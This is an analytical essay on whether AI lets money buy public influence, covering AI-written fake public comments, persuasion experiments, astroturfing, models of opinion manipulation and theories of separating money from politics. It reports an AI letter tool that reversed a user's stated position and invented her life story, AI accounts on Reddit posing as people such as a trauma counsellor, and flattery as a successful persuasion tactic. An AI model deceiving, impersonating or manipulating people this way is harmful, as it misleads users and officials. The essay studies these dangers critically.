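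Even a letter that a real person chooses to send may not express what that person thinks. In 2026 a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities ran a website that helped people write to California's attorney general in support of Paramount's $111 billion merger with Warner Bros. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026) recounts that Rachel Antell, an archival film producer, tried to use the site to oppose the merger, but its AI tool wrote a letter in favour and invented a life story for her. The group doesn't name its donors and denies that Paramount funds it directly. Antell noticed the change because she was testing the tool, but somebody in a hurry might have sent the letter.

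Copying campaign text into public submissions is not new. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reports that 26 per cent of individual vapers' submissions to an Australian government consultation contained text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry. Many of these people presumably opposed the reforms. The submissions still misled officials, because they hid the industry's part in producing them and let it avoid the conflict-of-interest questions a company would have had to answer.

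Researchers could count those submissions because the wording repeated. Repetition also exposed the 2017 fakes and, in a different form, the British bots. A campaign that gives each sender a differently worded letter can be detected only through technical traces, such as internet addresses and timing, or denials from the supposed senders. The known cases are therefore mostly the careless ones, and they are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

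### Whether legislators notice

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators treat AI letters differently from letters written by people. Students wrote letters on six issues, from the left and from the right, and Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3 on them to write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators and compared the reply rates. They report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that the rates differed by only 2 per cent overall. The rates were practically the same on guns and health care, but legislators answered the AI's letters about 4 per cent less often on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

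None of the letters in the experiment came from a real constituent. Students wrote some and GPT-3 wrote the rest, and GPT-3's were about as convincing. A lobbying firm could always have hired students to write such letters, but with AI it can carry out the same deception at any volume without them.

A reply is also weak evidence of influence. An office that sends a polite reply to every letter would treat human and machine letters alike, and neither would have affected a vote. At least some legislators read with care. One generated letter introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father, and Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* quotes a reply asking whether the writer's name really was Rebecca. Newer models seldom make that kind of mistake, so legislators can probably rely on writing quality to detect machine letters even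 less now than in 2020.

AI comments may still differ from the public's in what they argue. *DOCKET* (2026) assembles 42.3 million comments on American federal rules and uses them to test language models. The models write about how a proposed rule should change, which is what an agency asks the public. Their answers sound like real comments, but they mostly repeat points made by governments and companies, and seldom those made by trade unions, campaign groups or individuals. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person doesn't fix this.

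If a nurse asks a chatbot for help with a comment on hospital staffing and gets back something close to what the hospital would have written, she may sincerely submit a comment that adds to the hospital's case. This is a smaller problem for a company that wants to look like a crowd of ordinary people, because it can supply its own arguments.

### Lobbying without a crowd

Most lobbying consists of finding the bills that affect a client, working out which clause matters, drafting a better one and getting it to someone who can put it in the law. This work doesn't depend on how many people support the client. The client usually appears under its own name, so its legitimacy comes from knowing the subject.

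Software can do much of the desk work of lobbying. John Nay's *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) describes an early attempt in which a model judged whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies, then drafted letters asking the bills' sponsors for changes. The model did somewhat better at judging relevance than a rule that called every bill irrelevant, but its immediate predecessor had done worse than that rule. Models have improved greatly since then, so reading bills is unlikely to still be the obstacle.

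The text of a comment can itself have a lot of influence. When agencies rewrite part of a rule, they adopt commenters' wording between 11 and 26 per cent of the time, according to *DOCKET*. A single comment can be enough, and a million copies of it would add nothing. With AI, a company that used to comment on the three rules that mattered most to it can now send a detailed brief on three hundred. Money could therefore buy influence over rules more directly, without any deception. A small organisation can do the same if it has something to say about the rule, but it is less likely to have the engineers and cost data that make a brief worth adopting.

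Getting a hearing from policymakers still takes people. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen showed in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had once worked for an American senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. Their knowledge of the law hadn't changed, so clients must have been paying for the connection. Money also helps with access. In an experiment Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked congressional offices for meetings. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices learned that the attendees were donors.

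Some lobbyists used to work for a senator, a personal connection that AI doesn't yet have. A legislator who relies on a lobbyist's word can also punish the lobbyist for lying by refusing the next meeting. If every interest can afford a good brief, personal connections probably matter more in setting one interest apart from another. That would help firms that already employ former officials more than a newcomer with a large software budget, at least until the newcomer hires some too.

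### Crowds of accounts

Politicians also judge the public mood from social media. Susan Lerner of Common Cause New York told Gothamist that relying on email was a weakness of the email experiment, because legislators spend more time reaching people on social media. A buyer who wants to fake public support may therefore prefer social media accounts to letters, and Doublespeed's clients can already rent thousands of accounts.

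Covert operations of this kind have often failed for lack of interest. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five that used its models, including one run by a commercial firm in Israel. None seemed to have gained much of an audience by using the models. Fake accounts have to compete for attention just as honest advertisers do, and those that mostly talk to each other are useless, though they cost little to run.

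Generated comments do better if they join a conversation that real people are already having. In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum whose members give awards to anyone who changes their view. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and earned over a hundred awards. Some posed as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. The members didn't know they were arguing with software, and many were furious when they found out. The experiment had no comparison group of human accounts, so it provides little evidence of whether a person would have done better or worse. But it suggests that a modest number of AI accounts can pass as members of a community for months.

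When forty participants agree in such a forum, an official has no good way of knowing whether they are forty different people. The same is true of every other count of opinion that is free to add to.

### When officials discount volume

Once officials know that letters are easy to forge, they may stop taking large numbers of them seriously, and money spent on forging them would be wasted. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to give less weight to the volume of mail and more to opinion polls and town meetings.

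The statute governing US federal rules doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they get, according to Marcum and Paine (2026) in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* It emphasizes the substance of the arguments. Marcum and Paine both once handled public comments as federal officials, and they think high totals can hide the few comments that contain useful information. Until recently, people could also raise the count of submitted comments on the government's website to any number they liked. Published comments on that site rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. A small number of heavily contested rules drew most of them, and the growth began long before ChatGPT.

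Letters lose some of their value when they are easy to write, even if every one is honest. From a letter that took an evening to write, an official learns both what the writer thinks and that the writer cares. Suppose 1,000 people feel strongly in favour of a rule and 10,000 are mildly against it. If writing takes an evening, only the 1,000 bother, and the official hears nothing but support. If it takes one click, everyone writes, and the official gets ten letters against for each one in favour. The second result is closer to a poll of everyone with an opinion, which may be an improvement, but the official can no longer tell who would be badly hurt by losing.

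Discounting responses is less effective than it seems when officials can't tell which ones are fake. Suppose the British health department had known that 76 per cent of its responses came from bots, but not which ones. Giving every response a quarter of its weight would still have left 81.3 per cent apparently opposed to the restrictions, because reducing both sides equally doesn't change the proportions. The department would have had to ignore the question altogether.

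A consultation that nobody trusted might have suited whoever sent the bots. About 80 per cent of the real respondents supported the restrictions, and those supporters would have lost good evidence. A side that expects to lose an honest count gains if officials stop counting. Forged letters can therefore be worth paying for even if they fool no one, provided they make the real ones too hard to find. The damage is greatest for the side with more genuine support, which is more worrying than if the fakes hurt every side equally.

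Whether an official adapts also depends on what the official needs. A regulator who has to defend a rule in court cares about arguments and evidence. An elected board member wants to know how many voters are angry, and 20,000 emails are at least a hint, regardless of any legal requirement to weigh substance. Someone like Pai, who has already decided, has no reason to look closely at comments that agree with him. Paying for false public support is probably most effective with officials who have already decided, though it gives them an excuse for the decision and doesn't change it.

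### Whose comments lose their weight

If the number of comments counts for less, influence shifts to evidence of support that is harder to fake, such as a good opinion poll. Polls are fairer than letters in some ways because they reach people who would never write. But a regional air authority can't commission a poll on every item, and most people have no opinion about the fee on a water heater until someone explains it. Turning up in person is also harder to fake. About 250 people joined the California board's meeting, in the room or online. But meetings favour people with a free evening, and a company can pay its staff to attend.

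Detailed evidence is also hard to fake, and organisations produce most of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how comments on American AI rules cite evidence, excluded comments shorter than two pages on the grounds that they rarely contain much substance. This removed 10,452 comments. About 80 per cent of them came from individuals, and nearly all the rest were form letters. The filter was reasonable for the study, but an agency that used it to save time would lose much of what ordinary people had sent, including short letters from people who live next to a regulated plant.

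The British department's method was gentler but still treated individuals differently from organisations. Officials read and sorted the organisations' written answers by hand. For individuals, software grouped similar answers, and at least two officials looked at each group with a sample of quotations. With 27,025 individuals and 896 organisations, the department had few obvious alternatives. But officials could miss an unusual point in an individual's answer that they would have read in an organisation's.

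Polished letters may also lose the signs of distress that would once have alerted an official. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) hypothesizes that civil servants will see less urgency in messages that AI has made more polite. If that is right, a person facing eviction who uses a chatbot to sound professional could get the same priority as someone asking about parking permits.

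Giving every message less weight doesn't help volunteers either. They could win back influence from a richer rival if audiences discounted only its automated messages, but an official who can't tell those from volunteers' messages discounts both. Volunteers can avoid this only by proving that they are real, for instance through identity checks. But as Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told *The Guardian*, "every barrier that keeps bots out also makes it harder for real people".

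AI could help officials read more comments as well as help campaigners write more. The British government has built a tool, Consult, that sorts responses to its consultations. The government runs about 500 consultations a year, and analysing the responses takes some 75,000 working days and £20 million in staff costs, according to Government Technology's *“Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation*. That averages 150 days and £40,000 per consultation. If reading responses took almost no staff time or money, officials would have less reason to discard short comments or rely on totals.

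How much this helps individuals depends on what officials ask the software to find. If they ask for the most common themes, a forger can still influence the result by sending more comments. A search for facts that no other comment mentions would be much harder to exploit by volume alone, though a forger could invent facts and somebody would have to check them. Such a search would also suit the public. *DOCKET* finds that commenters on American rules draw on specialised knowledge about a third of the time, which is more than the public's reputation for sending form letters suggests. A furnace installer who knows that a new model won't fit in older flats, for example, would need to say so only once.

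## Whether purchased influence is flexible influence

A company that pays for 20,000 emails against a fee on gas furnaces can't reuse them the next year in a dispute over warehouses, though it could have spent the money on either campaign. This difference matters for the strategy-stealing assumption, which concerns flexible influence, meaning influence that its holder can decide later how to use.

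If AI lets people buy opinion, money becomes more flexible because it can buy one more thing, but the opinion itself may not be flexible at all. Similarly, money is more useful if it can buy theatre tickets as well as food, but each ticket is still good for only one play on one night. A rich group could stay richer than others for decades, yet it might lose its advantage in opinion once it stops paying for it.

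People can save money, use it for a new purpose or give it to someone else, and rivals can usually copy how they made it. Most of these things are much harder to do with purchased opinion.

### What a buyer can do with an opinion

A change in public opinion is hard to buy early and save for later. People who talked to a persuasive AI had lost about 85 per cent of the change in their views within 5 to 10 months, and *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult at scale even when AI is everywhere. A group that doesn't yet know what it will want should therefore keep its money and spend it on persuasion later, even if advertising costs more near an election.

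A buyer can preserve a brief shift in opinion by turning it into a law, but doing so commits the influence to one purpose. The economics courses for judges came closer to stored influence, because they changed how judges approached whole classes of cases for years. But the donors couldn't choose which cases the teaching would affect.

Persuasion does produce a flexible resource when it leads people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that donations flow to the organisations whose appeals move donors most. A charity that raises an extra £10,000 can save the money or, within its promises to donors, spend it on something new. A campaign that persuades people to support a carbon tax gains nothing it can save or redirect in this way.

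Switching an opinion to a new purpose is also difficult. Persuading someone to accept a food additive doesn't also persuade them to accept a new pesticide. Persuasion does spill over somewhat, but the buyer doesn't choose which other beliefs it affects. Costello and colleagues found that when an AI persuaded people of one conspiracy theory, they also came to believe more in others that the conversation hadn't covered.

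Trust in an adviser is more promising, because the adviser can use it on any subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The first four conversations gave the AI a record of being right or wrong, and the fifth tested how much people relied on it. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a reliable AI 67 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 21 per cent. People who didn't get that feedback followed an always-wrong AI 48 per cent of the time and an always-right one 38 per cent.

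In the first experiment, an AI that had been right four times could still mislead people with a false fifth answer. That answer shifted their confidence about as much as the AI's answers did on average, though only 24 people received a false answer after four correct ones. But the good record seems to have added little to the AI's influence. People relied heavily on the AI from the start and became warier only when they saw it make mistakes. They also followed its advice 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human advisers.

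Whoever controls a popular chatbot may therefore be able to redirect its users' existing trust toward politics, where questions seldom have an answer that would expose a bad adviser. But trust may not carry over easily from physics puzzles to politics. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, a chatbot's quiet political arguments hardly changed its users' views.

A buyer also can't resell a change in public opinion. If a food company spends $5 million making the public comfortable with an additive, every competitor that uses the additive benefits too, and the company can't charge them for it. But the company can sell its means of persuasion, such as a mailing list, a popular account or a record of which messages worked, because another buyer can use them for a different cause. This makes them more flexible than the opinions they help change.

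Some of the benefit may go to whoever next uses a chatbot for persuasion, whatever the cause, because people may trust AI more after it has persuaded them. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of one.

Purchased influence is easier for rivals to copy than influence that rests on personal standing. A rival with the same budget can rent the same model and bid for the same advertising slots, but it could never have copied a bishop's standing with a congregation. The copy may still be imperfect, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own prior beliefs. The judge in those debates was another model, so the result may not hold for voters.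 If it does, two groups could pay the same price for the same model and one could get more persuasive arguments than the other, without anyone intending it.

### Why a ruler might want a divided public

A buyer who can't control public opinion permanently may still want it to be cheap to shift again. Kunievsky's *Polarization by Design* models this mathematically. In each period, a ruling elite wants one of two policies, depending on events, and doesn't know which it will want next. For example, a government might welcome foreign workers in a boom and want to keep them out in a recession. The elite needs majority support for its policy, but if the public is split exactly 50–50, it can choose either one.

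The elite can pay to move public support. The cost is convex: each further point costs more than the last, because persuading a few people is easier than persuading a whole society. Let H be the value of getting the right policy and c(x) the cost of moving support by x. If the elite cares only about the present, it moves support to 50 per cent when doing so costs less than H, and otherwise spends nothing. It never goes past 50 per cent, since extra support would cost more and bring no benefit. The furthest it will move opinion is the distance Δ at which c(Δ) = H.

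As an illustration, suppose the policy is worth 1 and moving support by x costs 100x², so moving it ten percentage points (x = 0.1) costs 1. Suppose AI then cuts the cost to 25x².

| Support for the elite's policy | Cost of a majority at 100x² | Cost of a majority at 25x² |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 35% | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 1.56 |

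When the cost of persuasion falls by three quarters, the elite becomes willing to move opinion twice as far. Before the price cut, it pays for a majority only if support is already at least 40 per cent. Afterwards, it does so from 30 per cent.

An elite that thinks ahead can save money by weakening support for a policy it currently wants. Suppose 60 per cent of the public support the policy, the elite has an even chance of wanting the opposite policy next period, and it cares equally about both periods. If shifting a share x of the public costs 100x², lowering support from 60 to 50 per cent next period would cost 1, so the expected cost of leaving opinion alone today is 0.5. If the elite instead spends 0.11 today to lower support to about 57 per cent, the expected cost of a later reversal falls to 0.22, for a total of 0.33.

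Kunievsky proves that the same pull exists when the game goes on indefinitely. A lone elite may leave opinion where it is, but whenever it intervenes, it moves opinion towards an even split. A divided public lets the elite change policy cheaply whichever way events turn out, but only if the elite still has money and is in office. Its flexibility therefore comes from those resources, and the divided public only reduces how much money it has to spend.

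Cheaper persuasion makes this behaviour worthwhile in more situations. In the example, the elite will weaken any majority of up to about 62 per cent when the cost is 100x², and up to about 74 per cent when it is 25x². But if the majority starts at 60 per cent, the elite reduces it to 57 per cent at either cost. Kunievsky proves that cheaper persuasion speeds up the drift towards an even split, but the proof holds the value of the future fixed. If persuasion stays cheap, later reversals are cheap too, so the elite has less reason to prepare for them. In this example, the two effects cancel exactly. Kunievsky's computed solutions for a longer game take both into account, and in them cheaper persuasion makes elites intervene more widely and move opinion faster.

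The argument applies mainly to buyers who expect to change their minds. A tobacco company wants roughly the same policy every year, so it has no use for a public that would be easy to turn against it.

### When a rival will be in power next

An even split is much less attractive if an opponent is about to take office, because the opponent can also change policy for almost nothing. In the second version of the model, two elites with opposite wishes take turns in power, and only the one in power can move opinion. The elite in office may now push support to the point where a reversal would cost its rival as much as it is worth. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". In the example, the semi-locks are at 40 and 60 per cent support when the cost is 100x², and at 30 and 70 per cent when it is 25x².

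Suppose support for the elite's policy stands at 55 per cent, with the rival due in office next and the same even chance that events will change what each side wants. If the elite does nothing, the rival will get its way whatever happens. Pushing support to 60 per cent costs 0.25 and stops the rival from reversing the policy. There is an even chance that the elite will still want that policy, so preventing a reversal is worth 0.5 to it, twice the cost.

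With cheaper persuasion, the elite would have to push support from 55 to 70 per cent to be safe. That costs 0.56, more than the 0.5 it could expect to gain, so it leaves opinion alone. If the cost fell below 4x², the elite could not lock in its position, because the rival could afford to reverse even unanimous support. Similarly, in Kunievsky's computed solutions for a long contest, the elites may keep the public fairly united when persuasion is expensive, but opinion converges on an even split when it is very cheap.

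A lock preserves influence but makes it less flexible. If events change and the elite that built the majority wants the opposite policy, it faces the same high cost of reversing that majority as its rival does.

All of this assumes that opinion stays where the elite puts it until someone pays to move it again. If opinion drifts back within months, as it mostly did after AI persuasion, a ruler gains little from preparing the public for a policy that may be years away, and locking opinion in place requires constant persuasion.

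The model also leaves out most of the people who try to shape opinion, including newspapers and opposition campaigns, and its citizens don't resent attempts to influence them. It assumes that persuading people of either policy costs the same. Polarisation in the model means only an even split on one question, so a calm disagreement about speed limits counts the same as a bitter one about immigration. Nobody has estimated the cost function, so the model can't predict when locks would stop working in any country.

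AI persuasion can also bring people closer together. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that chatbots significantly reduced polarisation in two randomised trials with representative American samples. This is consistent with Kunievsky's model, which is about what rulers would choose to do with the technology. But it means that division would be someone's choice, and a ruler with different aims could use the same tools to reduce it.

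### Some causes are easier to sell

If everyone can buy persuasion at the same price, groups with equal money will find it easier to copy one another. That supports the strategy-stealing assumption, at least among groups with money.

But copying a campaign gives equal results only if the causes are equally persuasive. Christiano uses the term "asymmetric persuasion" for cases where they aren't, and credits Wei Dai with drawing attention to the problem. His example is a simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe", which might win people over more easily than subtle and complicated values. Its supporters could then gain influence through persuasion, while a group with subtler values couldn't gain as much with the same money.

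A small advantage can grow if persuasion brings in resources. Suppose two causes start with equal budgets, one is 20 per cent more effective per dollar, and each side's share of influence becomes its share of the next round's money. The more effective cause has 55 per cent of the influence after one round, 71 per cent after five and 86 per cent after ten. This growth depends on converts giving money or time. If they only agree, the more effective cause stays at 55 per cent.

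The conspiracy theory experiments by Costello and colleagues are the clearest test of whether truth gives a cause an advantage. They fact-checked the theories and found about nine in ten to be false. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The standard version of the model had similar effects.

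When the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. If these figures measure the influence each side gets for its money, the sceptical side's share at equal budgets would rise from 52 per cent with the ordinary instructions to 71 per cent with the accuracy rule. A supplier could therefore give one side a large advantage with a single instruction.

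Even without such a rule, the true side had some advantages. In the experiment without safeguards, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Arguing against the theories also had a large effect on the mock social media posts that people wrote afterwards, while arguing for them had little. So the AI could make people more inclined to believe a falsehood without making them much more inclined to share it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, however, true answers were easier to argue for only when people were already confident.

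Most people would welcome an advantage for true claims. Christiano likewise accepts that good arguments should change people's values, and thinks later generations may be wiser than his own. But he worries about arguments that succeed for reasons other than being good. If a computer search through every possible argument found one that made people want to maximise complexity, he wouldn't conclude that they were right to want it.

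In a comment sorting Christiano's list of failures, Lukas Finnveden groups values that are easy to argue for with goals that are easy to check. An AI or institution that raises sales is easier to build than one that makes people wiser, because anyone can count sales. Both kinds of goal attract influence more easily than others do, whoever holds them.

Finnveden attributes other failures to the total amount of influence not being fixed. A small group has less reason than a large one to protect something that everyone uses, but it benefits just as much when others protect it. For example, an advocacy group that floods a consultation with forged letters gets the whole benefit if the letters work, but suffers only a small part of the damage to public trust. The same strategy wouldn't work as well for larger groups, because they would suffer more of the damage themselves.

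### Changing what the buyer wants

The remaining failures in Finnveden's sorting arise because, besides influence, people want to stay alive and to keep in touch with the world without losing their sanity. An AI with a fixed aim has no such needs and can take risks that people can't.

Contact with the world is risky because it exposes people to persuasion, a problem Christiano calls "persuasion as fragility". If an AI's instructions amount to "whatever Paul wants", an opponent can make the AI work for the opponent's aims by changing what Paul wants, without defeating the AI or hurting Paul. Paul could protect himself by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but most people would find that a very large sacrifice.

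The same weakness affects a rich donor, whose money is flexible only because the donor can decide later how to use it. Chen and colleagues estimated that changing one opinion costs $74 when listeners are found through Meta. At that price, a gift of $1 million would win over about 13,500 people. Someone who persuades the donor to support a different cause redirects all of that persuasion by changing one mind, so influencing donors becomes more valuable as their money can buy more.

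Rich people have always attracted flatterers, and they often employ staff to keep flatterers away. AI advisers may be harder to screen. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the persuasive strategy most closely associated with success, and that people who enjoy demanding thinking were best at resisting persuasion. These are correlations from conversations about puzzles, and a donor with time to take other advice may be harder to persuade. But a donor who asks the same chatbot which charities to support and how to assess its recommendations has no independent check on it.

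Donors also differ in how exposed they are to persuasion. A narrow charter protects a foundation's aims by making them hard to change, but it also makes the foundation less flexible. A donor who is open to new causes and free to fund them can adapt more easily, but is also easier to sway.

In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Wei Dai doubts that people could keep up even if their AI served them faithfully. He compares them to someone playing chess against a superhuman opponent. The player can see the opponent gaining better positions, but can match it only by handing every move to another AI that simply tries to win. A campaign manager who insists on approving each message would face a similar problem against a rival who lets an AI run the whole campaign.

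Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano argued that the human side's AI wouldn't have to observe and copy its opponent's moves, because it would use the same methods to find good strategies. Its instructions would be to gather resources that the user could direct later. This argument seems good when the aim is to earn money, but it is weaker for persuasion. The manager may refuse an effective message because it is misleading or cruel, which gives a rival without those scruples an advantage that the manager doesn't want to copy.

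Wei Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, also doubts that a defence will come soon. He thinks that protecting people from AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it has gone well. Judging by progress in comparable fields, he expects this to take at least several decades, and perhaps to require a long pause in AI development. That standard may be too demanding for everyday purposes. Telling a model to argue accurately made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, without anyone first having to settle what good reasoning is. But an accuracy rule helps less with questions about what to value, where there may be no fact to check.

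### Competing now and deciding later

Christiano proposes separating deliberation from competition. Deliberation is how people work out what they want, by thinking, learning and talking through disagreements. Competition includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the future. They could stop competing until they settle their differences, but they would have to halt anything that might give one of them an advantage, including much of the economy. Christiano suggests each could instead have an AI that earns money and keeps its owner safe. Once Alice and Bob knew what they wanted, they would tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gathered.

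The plan depends on something like strategy-stealing. If Alice's AI can gather resources as well as Bob's, neither Alice nor Bob loses by taking time to think. The plan also depends on influence that lasts, so Alice's AI would do better to accumulate money than favourable opinions.

Persuasion is the hardest part of the plan, as Christiano admits, because it belongs to both deliberation and competition. Alice may learn something important from Bob, and Bob may use the same conversation to manipulate her. They could deliberate separately for a long time, but then they couldn't learn from each other, and one of them might come back hostile. They could also agree not to manipulate each other, preferably before either knows who will end up more powerful, because once Alice is clearly ahead, she has less reason to accept terms that protect Bob.

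When influence is for sale, the result of deliberation depends partly on who has been winning the competition for money. This can happen even if strategy-stealing works perfectly. Two equally rich groups may copy each other's campaigns and stay level, while the public they are trying to persuade ends up with opinions it wouldn't otherwise have reached. The strategy-stealing assumption is about the competitors' relative shares of influence, so people who are only the audience aren't protected even when it holds.

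Christiano expects that any attempt to keep deliberation separate would leave less room for some kinds of persuasion, such as buying advertisements. This would hurt people with a lot of money to spend and people whose views sound best in a shouting match. They would have reason to use their advantages to block the change while they still could.

Wei Dai questions whether people would deliberate well if nothing forced them to. He argues that Enlightenment standards of reasoning spread largely because societies adopted them to compete or had them imposed by conquest. Without that pressure, he says, a society can quickly slide into worse habits of thought, and nobody knows how to prevent it. Christiano shares some of this concern, since competition now takes influence away from groups that keep getting the facts wrong.

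Competition through paid persuasion seems to provide little of that discipline. A company that misjudges its market loses money, and a general who misreads the ground loses battles, but an advocate who gets the facts wrong loses much less if listeners can't tell. In most of the experiments on AI persuasion, listeners could not tell when the facts were wrong.

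## Whether barriers between money and influence protected people, and which can be kept

Listeners who can't tell good facts from bad ones need some other protection against whoever pays for the most persuasion. Laws blocked a few ways of buying influence, such as buying votes, and many others were too expensive or needed too many willing helpers. AI leaves the laws in place but removes much of the cost and the need for helpers.

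### Walzer's separate spheres

Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) starts from the observation that people compete for many goods, including money, public office, education, honours and love. He thought inequality in any one of them was tolerable as long as the winners couldn't use their advantage to gain the others. In his view, a society can tolerate a few people owning yachts, but not their also being able to buy court rulings and seats in the legislature. He used the term "complex equality" for a society that keeps these advantages separate, so that different people come out ahead in different spheres and nobody dominates everyone else.

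Money is especially likely to spill over into other areas of life because people accept it for almost anything, so every society blocks some exchanges. *Spheres of Justice* lists many of these, and the blog post *Spheres of Justice #6* (merjet46, 2019) summarises them. Citizens can't sell their votes, officials can't sell their decisions, and nobody can buy an exemption from jury duty, a Pulitzer Prize or a friend. Walzer wanted to limit where money could be used, but he accepted markets in their proper place.

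The items on the list differ in how much legal protection they need. Someone who pays a person to act as a friend doesn't get a friend, and a prize is worth very little if everyone knows the winner bought it. But a bought vote counts as much as any other, so the law has to forbid the sale. Cultural influence is partly like the prize and partly like the vote. Paid support loses its value once people know about the payment, but a changed opinion affects how someone votes regardless of what changed it.

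Ronald Dworkin reviewed Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* for The New York Review of Books in 1983 and thought its theory failed wherever people disagreed. Walzer took the rules for each sphere from a society's shared understandings, but Americans have no shared understanding of money in politics. Dworkin pointed out that wealth mostly works by buying television time, not votes. Some people say that money shouldn't buy office, and others reply that limits on campaign spending violate free speech. Walzer thought a society should be faithful to such disagreements and provide channels for expressing them. Dworkin couldn't see what that would mean for a country that has to decide whether political action committees may finance campaigns.

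Whether money should buy automated advocacy is disputed, as it is for television time. Paying for a chatbot that argues with a million voters is a little like advertising shoes and a little like buying votes, and custom doesn't settle which comparison is better. Dworkin's objection seems right to that extent. But Walzer wants barriers because people who can buy everything with one good can dominate those who lack it, and that reason doesn't depend on custom.

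### Why money took so long to become standing

In *The Forms of Capital*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1986) distinguished economic capital from cultural capital, such as education and taste, and from social capital, which consists of useful connections. People can turn money into the other two, but only with work. They have to spend their own time becoming cultivated, which Bourdieu compared to getting a suntan, because nobody else can do it for them. Connections become useful only after years of visits and favours that seem to be for their own sake. The delay is essential because it makes a returned favour look like gratitude rather than payment.

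A rich buyer can instead hire a person who already has the standing. Bourdieu asked how anyone could do this "without buying the person", since a professor known to be on the payroll no longer makes a cause look independent. The buyer has to disguise the dependence or loosen it, and Bourdieu thought that whatever disguises the money also raises the risk of losing the money. Guests can be ungrateful, and experts can reach conclusions the buyer doesn't want. The donors behind Manne's courses for judges took this kind of risk by not controlling the courses, which looked respectable partly for that reason.

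AI gives buyers of influence better terms. A fake account posing as a trauma counsellor appears independent and writes whatever its owner wants, so the owner no longer risks ingratitude, only discovery. But software cannot supply the years a senator has spent working with a former aide. Bourdieu measured the conversion of one form of capital into another by the labour-time it takes. AI saves most of the time people spend writing and arguing, but very little of the time two people need to learn to trust each other.

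### Whom the barriers sheltered

Bourdieu did not admire these barriers, because he thought they mainly hid inheritance. Children of educated families acquire cultural capital from birth, and schools later certify it as natural talent. People with a great name, who are "known to more people than they know", make connections easily because others seek them out. A barrier that keeps out money leaves these advantages in place. For a shopkeeper who has grown rich but can't get a hearing from the county's old families, buying newspaper advertising may be the only way to be heard. Walzer himself, according to merjet46, blamed gross inequalities more on status hierarchies and organisational power than on free exchange.

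So convertibility can free some outsiders but not others. Suppose three parties compete for influence in a town, and each party's weight is its standing plus k times its money, where k is how readily money converts into influence. The old family has 6 units of standing and 3 of money, the newcomer has 1 and 6, and the tenants' union has 3 and 1.

| k | Old family | Newcomer | Tenants' union |
|---|---|---|---|
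| 0 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 4 | 36% | 50% | 14% |

The newcomer gains influence and the old family loses it, as the objection predicts. But the tenants lose more than half of theirs, because they started with more standing than money. The numbers are invented, and a union with rich backers and few members would do better than the tenants. Still, the example shows why people who all call themselves outsiders can disagree about whether money should count for more.

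### Whether payment makes any difference

A more radical objection is that paying for influence isn't wrong at all. In *If You May Do It for Free*, the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that people may do for money whatever they may do for free. They agree that nobody should sell slaves, but only because nobody should own any. A longer version, a chapter in their book *Markets without Limits*, applies the principle to elections. In one example, an activist named Natalie pays Mary, who hadn't planned to vote, $100 to vote for the Democrats, and Mary does. If it would have been all right for Mary to vote that way unpaid, they think it is also all right for her to do it for $100. They take the same view of product placement. A film's writers may put the hero in an Audi because they like Audis, so they may also do it because Audi pays them.

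To prove them wrong, a critic has to find something that people may give away but may not sell under any arrangement. Ilya Somin, a legal scholar who agrees with most of their book, thinks that in practice votes shouldn't be sold. Historically, nearly all buyers have paid for votes that served the buyer, and Somin wouldn't trust any government to separate those purchases from ones that might improve elections, such as paying citizens to think harder before they vote. Voters also make decisions for strangers, who can't opt out of the result.

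Benjamin Barber, a political theorist who disliked almost everything about the book, gave an example that applies better to buying attention than to buying votes. Someone who hates a singer could buy every ticket to a concert and leave the hall empty. Each sale would be unobjectionable, yet nobody would hear the singer. Similarly, someone who bought every advertising slot in the last week of a referendum campaign would leave the other side unable to advertise. Brennan and Jaworski can reply that they don't object to rules about how things are sold, such as a limit on tickets per customer, but accepting such rules gives regulators most of what they would want.

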